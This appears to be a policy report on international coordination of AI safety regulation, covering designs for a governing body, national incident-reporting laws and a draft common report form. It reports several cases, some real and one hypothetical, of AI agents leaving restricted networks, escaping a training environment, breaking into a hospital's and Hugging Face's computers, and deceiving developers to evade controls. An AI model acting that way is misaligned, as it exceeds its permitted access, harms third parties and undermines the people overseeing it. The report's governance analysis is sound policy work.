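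Now suppose that other countries detect a lax regulator with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*. If B is strict, relaxing gives A an expected payoff of 4 − *pF*. A does at least as well by staying strict if

3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, or *pF* ≥ 1.

The chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must therefore be at least 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the chance is one in two, but a chance of one in five requires a penalty of 5, which is more than a country can win in any outcome of the game. A body that is bad at detecting lax regulation therefore needs very heavy penalties, which its members may be reluctant to impose.

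The result changes if the only lax country gets 2 instead of 4. When B is strict, A now gets 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax, so neither country wants to relax its rules first. Two lax countries may still both stay lax, because a country that tightens its rules alone falls from 1 to 0. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A believes that B will be strict with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from strict rules and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from lax rules. Strict rules are better for A when *q* is above one half.

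A forum without sanctions can help in this second game. Through it, A can learn what B's rules are, how B enforces them and what B did about the last incident. This can raise A's confidence that B will keep strict rules above one half, and that reassurance is then enough to sustain strict rules. In the original game, the same meetings would change nothing if the countries played only once.

However, regulators deal with one another for years, so even a forum without formal penalties might work in the original game. Suppose the countries choose again every year, and each would stay lax permanently after seeing the other relax. A country that relaxes then gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. The loss is at least as large as the gain if the country values each year's payoff at least a third as much as the previous year's. Most governments are probably that patient about ordinary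 regulation, but one that expects a one-year lead in AI to be decisive may not be. The threat of staying lax also works only if each country notices when the other relaxes.

### Do AI companies leave?

Whether the real game is closer to the 4 or the 2 depends partly on whether AI companies move to countries with laxer rules. Clear cases of a frontier developer moving because of safety regulation are hard to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco while subject to California's SB 53. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but press reports attributed the move mainly to American restrictions on investment and chips.

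Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in the EU, citing regulation. Google held back its Bard chatbot in 2023 after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its models for handling both images and text in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how developers respond to safety rules. Google's and Apple's delays were also temporary.

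Withholding products from the strict country hurts it without helping the lax one much. In the game with the 2, this might lower the payoff for being the only strict country from 0 to −1. A would then need to be two-thirds sure, instead of half sure, that B would choose strict rules before choosing them itself. This makes reassurance harder, but it can still work, unlike in the original dilemma.

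Governments may also give in to threats that companies would never carry out. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, although he said he objected to how it chose which models to cover. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay several deadlines for high-risk AI systems to late 2027 and 2028, but left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, according to TechStory. The pressure seems real, but governments have not given in everywhere.

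The two countries in the game are also equals, unlike the United States and the EU. Most leading developers are already in the United States. The EU has few of them to lose and a large market to offer them, and opponents of a forum see that market as a substitute for a forum.

### The case against a forum

A company that sells in a large market often finds it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. In August the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not have to negotiate with their home governments. If developers must follow EU rules wherever they are based, a country with lax rules has less to offer them,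 and the 4 in the game shrinks towards 2 without any diplomacy.

This is a serious objection, but a market's rules apply only within that market. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), and the Act exempts research. The Commission was nevertheless preparing formal investigations in early December. If the Act is found not to cover the incidents, the Commission will need help from the authorities where developers build and test their models. Even if the Act does cover them, countries outside the EU, such as Thailand, will not automatically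 learn what the Commission finds.

Opponents also point out that different rules let governments learn from one another. The American judge Louis Brandeis made this argument in 1932, describing US states as laboratories for new policies. Nobody yet knows whether Europe's powers to inspect models, California's incident reports or China's compulsory assessments do most to reduce accidents. If every country adopted the same approach now, governments could not compare the results of different ones.

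Governments can learn from one another only if they can compare results, and few collect incident reports consistently. A forum could help by asking members to record the same basic facts while keeping their own laws. But officials who meet regularly to align their rules will probably make them more alike, whether or not there is evidence yet about which rules work. The meetings would also take time from staff the authorities badly need at home, such as the EU's few model evaluators.

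There is more reason now than a few years ago to worry that early harmonisation could make bad rules hard to change. A duty that begins when a company puts a model on the market looked sensible when lawmakers were thinking mainly about customers. The Hugging Face break-in then showed that an unreleased model could do serious damage. If a forum had persuaded thirty countries to copy the European wording in 2024, all thirty would now have the same gap and would have to agree on how to close it.

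Fixed technical thresholds can also go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the drop comes from methods that need fewer calculations, so a model below the threshold can eventually match older ones above it.

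National laws can entrench mistakes, just as international rules can, and a government drafting alone may copy the European wording simply because it is available. This risk is greatest when an international forum starts with binding rules. If the forum started by exchanging incident reports, a country writing its first AI law in 2027 could learn from the Hugging Face case that its rules should cover models before release, and still decide how to cover them.

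## What designs have been put forward for the body?

The designs range from regular contact between national institutes to an inspectorate that could stop a company from training a model. Researchers have written mainly about how the body would check on countries or companies, while AI companies have said more about who should lead it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the most detailed designs, an International AI Organization that would inspect governments and leave companies to their national regulators.

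### Certifying countries

In one design, called jurisdictional certification, the body would certify countries that regulate AI properly, not individual companies or models. Certified countries would then refuse AI products from uncertified countries. The idea comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies assess states and leave most of the penalties to other states.

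Suppose that the country where the company trained its model in the hospital case wants a certificate. Its regulator would first help to write the standards, together with other regulators, companies and academics. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with three kinds of licence, which each country would issue under its own law:

- A developer would need a licence for any model that takes more than 10^24 calculations to train. It would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance.
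- The company would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

The thresholds for models and data centres are consistent with each other. An advanced AI chip of 2023 could do about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so a thousand of them would need about 2.5 million seconds, or a month, to reach 10^24 calculations. A developer that wanted to avoid the data centre rules would have to train for much longer or split the work between several small sites. Trager and colleagues noted this loophole and suggested that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are. They also expected the model threshold to need adjusting. By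 late 2026, 10^24 would cover many models well behind the frontier.

Once the training country had put the standards into law, the organisation would assess whether that country's regulator could enforce them. In the hospital case, assessors might ask whether the regulator had received the developer's test results before release and whether anyone had acted on them. The organisation could also keep a register of who owns advanced chips. A country that had imported 50,000 of them but reported no large training runs would need to explain how they were being used.

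A country with few experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies. The country would still have to impose any penalties itself, but it would not need to build its own technical agency. This option would suit Kenya better than the United States, which has the expertise and would not want foreign inspectors to have access to its developers' trade secrets.

A certificate would let the training country's companies sell to the other members and, if the members had also agreed on export controls, buy chips from them. The import rule covers any product whose developers used AI from an uncertified country. Read literally, it could keep out a car because its engineers had used a chatbot from such a country. Customs officers would struggle to detect this, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

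A stronger version of the proposal would certify a country only if it adopted the restrictions on trade with uncertified countries. Governments often leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, because they would lose trade too. Under this version, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

### Losing the certificate

Trager and colleagues explain what an uncertified country would lose in much more detail than how a country would lose its certificate. If the developer's next model broke into another hospital, and the regulator closed the case under pressure from ministers without asking for the test logs, the organisation would presumably investigate, give the country some time to reopen the case, and withdraw the certificate if it refused. Somebody would have to decide in advance who votes on withdrawal, how long the country has and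 whether it can appeal.

After the withdrawal, other members would use their own laws to shut out the country's AI products and perhaps stop selling it chips. This would hurt every developer in the country, including those that had done nothing wrong, but it would also give careful companies a strong reason to demand a competent regulator.

If the country is large enough, though, the other members might suffer more than it does. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key state left the stronger version, others could leave in turn. The members might then fall back on the weaker version, if the agreement survived at all.

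The United States would pose this problem from the start. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon introduce licensing or something close to it, along with liability for harm. Three years later, the American government still asks developers for access to their models, and they can decline. Under the suggested standards the United States could not get a certificate, so members would have to ban products from most of the world's leading developers, which they would be very unlikely to do. The organisation would therefore have to start with weaker standards than licensing or wait for Congress to act.

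### Who would run it?

Trager and colleagues leave the legal form open. The organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. They hesitate over the UN because the interests of the Security Council's five permanent members diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. For example, the nuclear-armed states all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but some of them compete to build the best AI.

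The board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, whichever they are at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Other seats would go to countries without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society groups. Reserved seats would make it easier to attract the United States and China. They would also give those two countries a say in how the board assesses their own regulators, so the board would need a rule that members step aside when it discusses their regulators.

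Leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators protects most trade secrets, but setting standards can expose some of them. To choose a sensible computing threshold, the organisation needs to know how efficient the latest training methods are. A company that had found a method ten times as efficient as its rivals' would want to keep it secret. Its government could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, but other members might suspect a trick. American allies already face a similar problem with the NSA's classified hacking test.

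The design also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought arms control would take longer. The exclusion was a reasonable way to start, but it means a government could avoid scrutiny by moving a risky project into its defence ministry.

They hoped that states could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but no such organisation exists yet. It is also unclear who would pay for one. Trager and colleagues suggest that a group of like-minded states could invest in setting it up, but do not say how those states would share the cost.

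### Inspecting companies

Ho and colleagues published a looser design a month before Trager's team, and several people worked on both. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Governments could run it alone or with companies and other groups.

Ho and colleagues' main contribution is to match the body's powers to its purpose. If governments only want to make their rules more alike, the body needs to write standards and help countries put them into practice, but it doesn't need to monitor anyone. If they want to restrain the rivalry between states, it has to monitor compliance and may have to control supplies such as chips. For the aim in between, safe development, Ho and colleagues answer "maybe" on both monitoring and supply controls. Some disagreements about how strong the body should be are therefore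 about its purpose.

Ho and colleagues would give other work to separate institutions: one to assess the science, one to widen access to advanced AI and one to research safety. This separation would let scientists report that a type of model is dangerous without also having to decide which country to penalise.

An "IAEA for AI" would go further and send international inspectors to the companies themselves. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested something like this in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023). The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company released a model.

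Such an agency would not depend on an honest national regulator. In the second hospital case, its inspectors could have requested the test logs directly after ministers pressured the regulator. But Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA's inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the most powerful countries, because that is where the leading developers are. The IAEA also refers serious violations to the Security Council, which is slow and political. The United States and China both have a veto, so either could block action against its own companies.

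Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and recommended a conditional treaty, which was meant to make strong powers easier to accept. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would trigger audits of the model, the company's information security and its governance. If the audits showed an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to pause. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order the pause.

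The advantage of a conditional treaty is that governments can sign it even if they disagree about how dangerous AI will become. A government that expects no serious danger for decades would have to accept some audits but would not expect a pause order, while one that expects danger next year would get a procedure for dealing with it.

However, the treaty would only postpone part of the disagreement, because governments would still have to decide later what counts as an unacceptable risk. They might have to do so while a developer was losing millions of dollars a day and its government was arguing that a rival country had cheated. Two institutes can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Most of today's institutes could not order a pause unless national legislatures gave them far more power.

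### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject several times in 2026, proposing a somewhat different body each time. In May it supported a US-led international body that would include China. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared three possible memberships for the institutes' standards work: the countries that signed the Seoul declaration, the United States and other signatories plus China, and every country that wants to take part. OpenAI's May proposal is closest to the second.

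In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organisation should ultimately coordinate the leading AI projects. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) One of its goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. This is a much bigger job than writing standards, since somebody would have to decide when to slow down and make sure everyone did. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* called the request somewhat awkward given OpenAI's own plans, which include building an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki would answer that they need such systems to make progress on safety. But those systems would probably also speed up frontier development, which the organisation might have to slow.

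In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Altman proposed a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman emphasises this reward for joining, whereas Trager and colleagues would mostly use the threat of losing trade. The two approaches can have much the same effect, because a country that broke the forum's rules could presumably lose its access to the technology.

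By September OpenAI was asking for something closer to the existing Network. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* mainly proposes a way of fitting national and international standards together, and common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reported that AI safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through the American testing centre. The reporting would cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world, and would have included the Hugging Face break-in.

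OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a network of national institutions that share methods and "recognize trusted evidence". This would be a form of mutual recognition, which the institutions could start on without a treaty. But the network would give a central role to an American centre that had stopped publishing its reports on models and had an acting head.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation at the UN that week, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a US-led global regulator. That would require the United States to be willing to lead, but President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as a "hoax", according to *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA.

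### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

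Altman and Brockman want to measure capability by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, assigns a probability to what comes next. If the correct continuations received the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gave every correct continuation a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A better model that gave each one a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. For example, companies might agree not to go below 6 (an invented figure) until they had shown that people could still monitor models at that level.

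Perplexity has an advantage for a regulator because developers can measure it during training and often predict it beforehand, without waiting for a finished model to carry out a hack. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same text, adjust for the different ways their models divide up words, and keep the text out of the training data. The score also leaves out much of what a developer adds later. Two models with equal perplexity can differ greatly at hacking if one has had extra training on long tasks and has better tools.

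Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word several years ago, when they were still much worse at most jobs. A regulator could use perplexity to judge which of two models is probably more capable, but would need other tests to find out whether people could still control that model.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. An international body could check compliance, but they addressed their request to companies, and a company could refuse if its country had no law requiring the limit.

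### What the companies stand to gain

The companies have a financial stake in these proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and predictable rules might reassure investors. Under Altman's July plan, countries that followed the rules would receive technology, much of it from American companies. OpenAI also says that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. If every company had to pause in such cases, OpenAI would lose less ground to competitors.

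OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wants frontier safety requirements to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and to exclude start-ups. He also supports independent assessments and mandatory incident reports, which would burden OpenAI. Critics of AI regulation often suspect large companies of wanting rules that only they can afford, and the evidence for that here is mixed. An outside body would still have to choose the thresholds, because a company could support strict rules in general and then argue for a limit just above its next model.

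Company employees also contributed to the academic designs. Two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, and some of Ho's worked at AI developers. This is less worrying than a company's own proposal, since university researchers also worked on both papers.

### An authority run by the industry

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning an industry-run standards authority modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it through fees.

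An industry body for AI could start sooner than any intergovernmental one. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", to complement mandatory rules. He wanted developers to begin by monitoring for models that break out of their limits, including models that only employees use. Engineers at the companies know more about this than most regulators do. The industry can also react fast. After the break-ins of 2026, the contractor Irregular warned the developers concerned within days.

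But the comparison with FINRA leaves out the government's role. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker expelled from FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary AI authority could keep selling its models.

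A voluntary authority might also conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Governments could solve this by approving the authority and making membership compulsory, as the United States did for brokers. The authority would then be a useful partner for an international body, which could check whether each government supervised its industry authority properly. Without that supervision, competitors would be judging one another and might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment.

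The authority does not seem to have been ready for that role by the end of November. When Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits, they did not name the authority or anyone else to check them.

### More power, fewer members

The table compares the designs. "Open" means that the proposal leaves the matter unsettled.

| Design | Who belongs | Who decides | What it sets | Whom it inspects | What follows a breach |
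|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | States, perhaps a small group at first | A board with seats for leading AI states and others | Minimum standards for countries, companies and data centres | Governments, and companies if their government asks | The country has no certificate, and members restrict trade with it |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, perhaps with companies and others | Open | Safety standards | Open; it may monitor compliance | Open |
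| "IAEA for AI" | States | The agency, with the Security Council for serious cases | Safety and security requirements | Companies above a threshold | Limits on release, or referral to the Security Council |
| Conditional treaty | States that sign | A network of AI safety institutes | A computing threshold and audits | Companies above the threshold | An order to pause |
| OpenAI's forum (July 2026) | Countries and companies, led by the United States | Open | Accepted standards | Open | Probably loss of access to the technology |
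| OpenAI's capability limits (November 2026) | AI companies | Open | Limits, and safeguards for passing them | Open | Open |
| Industry authority on the FINRA model | AI companies | The companies | Industry standards | Probably its members | At most a fine or expulsion, if it follows FINRA |

The more power a body has to inspect and make decisions, the fewer states are likely to accept it. Most governments could join a forum that shares test methods without changing any laws. To join the International AI Organization, they would have to regulate their companies to a common standard and let outsiders judge the result. Under the conditional treaty, they would have to let foreign officials help decide whether one of their most valuable companies could continue its work.

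Trager and colleagues accept that their stronger version would need more political will, and they suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join later. Its members could agree faster and would trust one another with more information. But countries outside the group would have had no say in the standards and might see little reason to follow them.

Which countries join matters more than how many. A strict body would cover very few frontier developers without the United States and China, even if a hundred other countries joined, because most of those developers are in these two countries. But these two governments have the most secrets to protect and the most to lose from an order to pause. The American government has not yet given its own testers a legal right to examine frontier models, so it is unlikely to give one to foreign inspectors first.

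## How could the body make safety rules consistent?

A body with no inspectors could still make its members' safety rules more alike. It could give them a shared report form, set minimum standards, get them to recognise one another's rules as equivalent, or persuade them all to pass the same law. Adopting a shared form would require almost no new legislation, while passing the same law everywhere would require a great deal.

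### Four methods

With a shared form for reporting serious incidents, each country would keep its own deadline and law, but every authority would ask for the same facts and define its terms in the same way. Regulators can often design their own forms, so many could start without going back to their parliaments. A company reporting to five countries would write one report instead of five, though it would still have to track five deadlines. The G7's Hiroshima process already has a shared questionnaire on safety practices, which companies fill in voluntarily. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's answers to it.

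A minimum standard might require a report within 15 days, and members could shorten that deadline but not lengthen it. Countries with no reporting law would have to pass one. This method saves companies the least, because they still have to meet the strictest member's deadline. Its main benefit is to safety, since every member would have a reporting rule.

Under equivalence, each country would accept a company that followed the other's rules, even if one required a report within three days and the other within 15. Parliaments would have to let their regulators do this. The company could then follow one set of rules, but the regulators would have the extra work of assessing each other's rules. Ten authorities would need 90 assessments if each assessed the other nine, but only ten if a central body compared each country's rules with one common standard.

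Identical rules would save companies the most, because they could follow one procedure in every country. The EU has such rules across its 27 members because its regulations apply directly and a common court interprets them. Countries outside the EU have no such court, so they could pass identical laws and still apply them differently. They would also have to amend those laws together to keep them identical.

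American states already provide for equivalence on a small scale. Under SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's own. A company can then comply with California's rule by opting to follow the federal one, but if it breaks the federal rule, it also violates California's. New York has a similar clause but requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

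These clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to the EU AI Office does not count in California. California's legislature could extend its clause to foreign laws with a short amendment, and an international body could advise on which laws qualify.

### What the laws require

The table compares the main duties on developers. The EU's duties come from the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing the code or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). "Calculations" are the computing operations that a developer uses to train a model.

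| Rules | Who is covered | Published safety framework | Report of a serious incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 calculations | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 2 to 15 days | No yearly audit, but outside evaluators test many models |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 calculations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes, for large developers | 15 days | No |
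| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Yes, for large developers | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | Yes, for large developers, from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models above 10^26 calculations that meet further tests | No; developers send their risk-management results to the ministry | No fixed deadline in the Act | No |
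| China's generative AI and cybersecurity rules | Public services that could influence opinion; network operators | No | Within hours, for significant network incidents | A security assessment before launch |

A model that took 5 × 10^25 calculations to train would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk, but not under the three American states' rules or South Korea's safety duties. California also considers revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little would not count as a large developer there. If it trained a model above California's threshold, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a safety framework, a document explaining how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

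China's generative AI rules have no computing threshold, so they cover even modest chatbots, but they do not require approval for a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The American laws, by contrast, require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. The Venice signatories wanted registration too, but these states will register the company rather than each model.

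California, New York and Illinois have similar AI safety laws because legislators copied other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York amended the law it had already passed, replacing its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed the third law in July 2026. The states therefore harmonised most of their rules in under a year without a national or international body.

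### One break-in under six sets of rules

Suppose an American company sells a model everywhere except China. The model took 3 × 10^26 calculations to train, and the company earns more than $500 million a year. An agent that the company's engineers use internally leaves its restricted network and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Belgium, which has to postpone operations for two days. The company learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model was responsible. On Thursday the hospital tells the company that one patient has suffered a lasting injury because of the delay.

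| Rules | Why the incident counts | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The model carried out a cyberattack | Saturday 6 March | EU AI Office |
| New York | The company lost control of a model, which injured someone | Sunday 7 March | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | As in New York | Sunday 7 March | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
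| California | As in New York | Friday 19 March | Office of Emergency Services |
| South Korea | It is a safety incident that the company's risk management has to cover | None fixed in the Act | Science ministry, in the company's risk-management results |
| China | It doesn't, because the hospital and the service are outside China | None | None |

The European deadline comes from the code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved, and ten days to report a death. The deadline for a breach is probably shorter because the breach may still be spreading. For a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure they have two days, which would have made the report due on Wednesday. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance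 on a related duty for high-risk AI systems counts an imminent threat to life as serious. The company's lawyers would probably argue that the disruption was reversible, since the hospital was working again after two days.

If the hospital were in China, it would itself have to report the attack. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators must report significant incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. But a victim may not know that an AI model was involved.

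If the patient were not injured, the company might have no obligations to the American states. The states count four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

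The rules for urgent warnings have the same weakness. All three states require a company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. But the break-in may not yet be a critical safety incident while the hospital is postponing operations and nobody has been hurt, so, read literally, the duty to warn of a possible death could begin only after the first injury.

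Neither the state laws nor the European code would clearly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The state laws clearly cover internal use, but nobody was reported hurt, so the clause on deception is the only one that might have applied. The European code covers cyberattacks without injuries and provides for reports "along the entire model lifecycle", but the underlying Act may not apply to a model that was never on the market. New York and Illinois copied California's definition before the break-in, so all three states may have the same gap.

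### A common report

The states ask only for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The EU code's list is much longer and includes the chain of events, the harm, and what the company wants authorities to do. A common form therefore needs the EU's list plus two items from the states. The draft below is filled in for the hospital case.

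| Item | Example | Main source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Company and contact | Name, country and the number of an engineer on duty | The Commission's draft template |
| Model and use | The model's name; the company's engineers were using it internally | EU code; the states for internal use |
| Dates | The attack began on 28 February; the company learned of it on 1 March | EU code and the states |
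| What happened | An agent left its restricted network and entered the hospital's computers with a stolen password | EU code and the states |
| Harm | One hospital in Belgium postponed operations for two days; one patient was injured | EU code |
| Why it is reportable | Cyberattack (EU); loss of control causing injury (the states) | The states |
| Evidence of the model's role | The company has logs of the agent's commands | EU code |
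| Response | The company shut the agent down and asks authorities to warn hospitals with the same software | EU code |
| Not yet known | Why the agent left its network | EU code |

The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft for high-risk systems, also has space for the estimated number of users affected and any further investigations the company plans. Under China's rules, network operators report similar facts about an incident's time, damage, likely cause and response.

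If the company sent this form within two days of learning that its model was involved, and updated it as soon as it heard about the patient, it would meet every deadline in the example. It would also need to telephone an authority within 24 hours if someone might die. The EU code then requires an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of doing so. The other authorities could receive copies.

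An optional page for near misses would be a useful addition. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It calls for data on near misses only where they may be connected to an incident the company is already reporting. When OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, there was no such incident to report yet.

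### Differences that no form can remove

The form gives authorities the same facts about an incident, but each law still determines whether the incident must be reported. California cannot require a report of an incident at a hospital in which no patient was injured, even if the form has a field for it. Legislators would have to change the definition of a reportable incident, most simply by adding serious unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whether or not anyone was hurt and whether or not the model was on sale.

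The deadlines also start at different moments. Europe's starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and New York's when the company has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. In the hospital case those moments were three days apart. An international body could recommend the earlier one, but companies would then report more false alarms.

A harder problem for an international body is who may read the report. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as permitted recipients. Illinois has nearly the same list. Neither law mentions foreign authorities, so officials in either state might need a new law before they could send the hospital's authority a copy. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The AI Act lets the Commission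 exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once they have a confidentiality agreement.

Until the laws change, the company could send the form to several authorities itself, or agree in advance to let them share it. California must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting in January 2027. That could help foreign authorities spot trends, but it would come much too late to warn another hospital.

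Companies will also write more cautiously if a report can lead to a fine or to the withdrawal of their model. The members could agree not to punish a company for reporting, while remaining free to punish the conduct it reported. Their courts would still differ, as would their rules on which documents a victim's lawyers can obtain, so the same frank report might expose a company to a costly lawsuit in some countries but not others.

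### Keeping a standard up to date

An agreement could put lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents and testing for hacking ability, in its main text and leave the numbers, tests and forms to a technical annex. The members' technical staff would propose changes to the annex, which might take effect after 90 days unless a third of the members objected. Some shipping treaties use a similar procedure for amendments. Governments that could not let a foreign committee change their companies' duties would have to adopt each new version by regulation.

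How often the members should review a computing threshold depends partly on how fast training methods improve. If the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall tenfold every two years, a threshold *T* has to fall to

*T* × 10^(−*t*/2)

after *t* years to catch equally capable models. A threshold of 10^26 would need to be about 3.2 × 10^25 after one year, and 10^25 after two. After two months it would need to fall by only about 17%.

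Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for both yearly and more frequent reviews. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested that states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise their threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revising it as often as every couple of months. Yearly reviews seem good enough for a rough filter, because the EU's and California's thresholds already differ by a factor of ten. An annex should allow an emergency review after a sudden advance.

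Members would first have to agree on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models may have to rise as companies use more computing power. California chose the second aim. From January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier, but the legislature would have to pass any change. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of Parliament, although Parliament and the member states can object.

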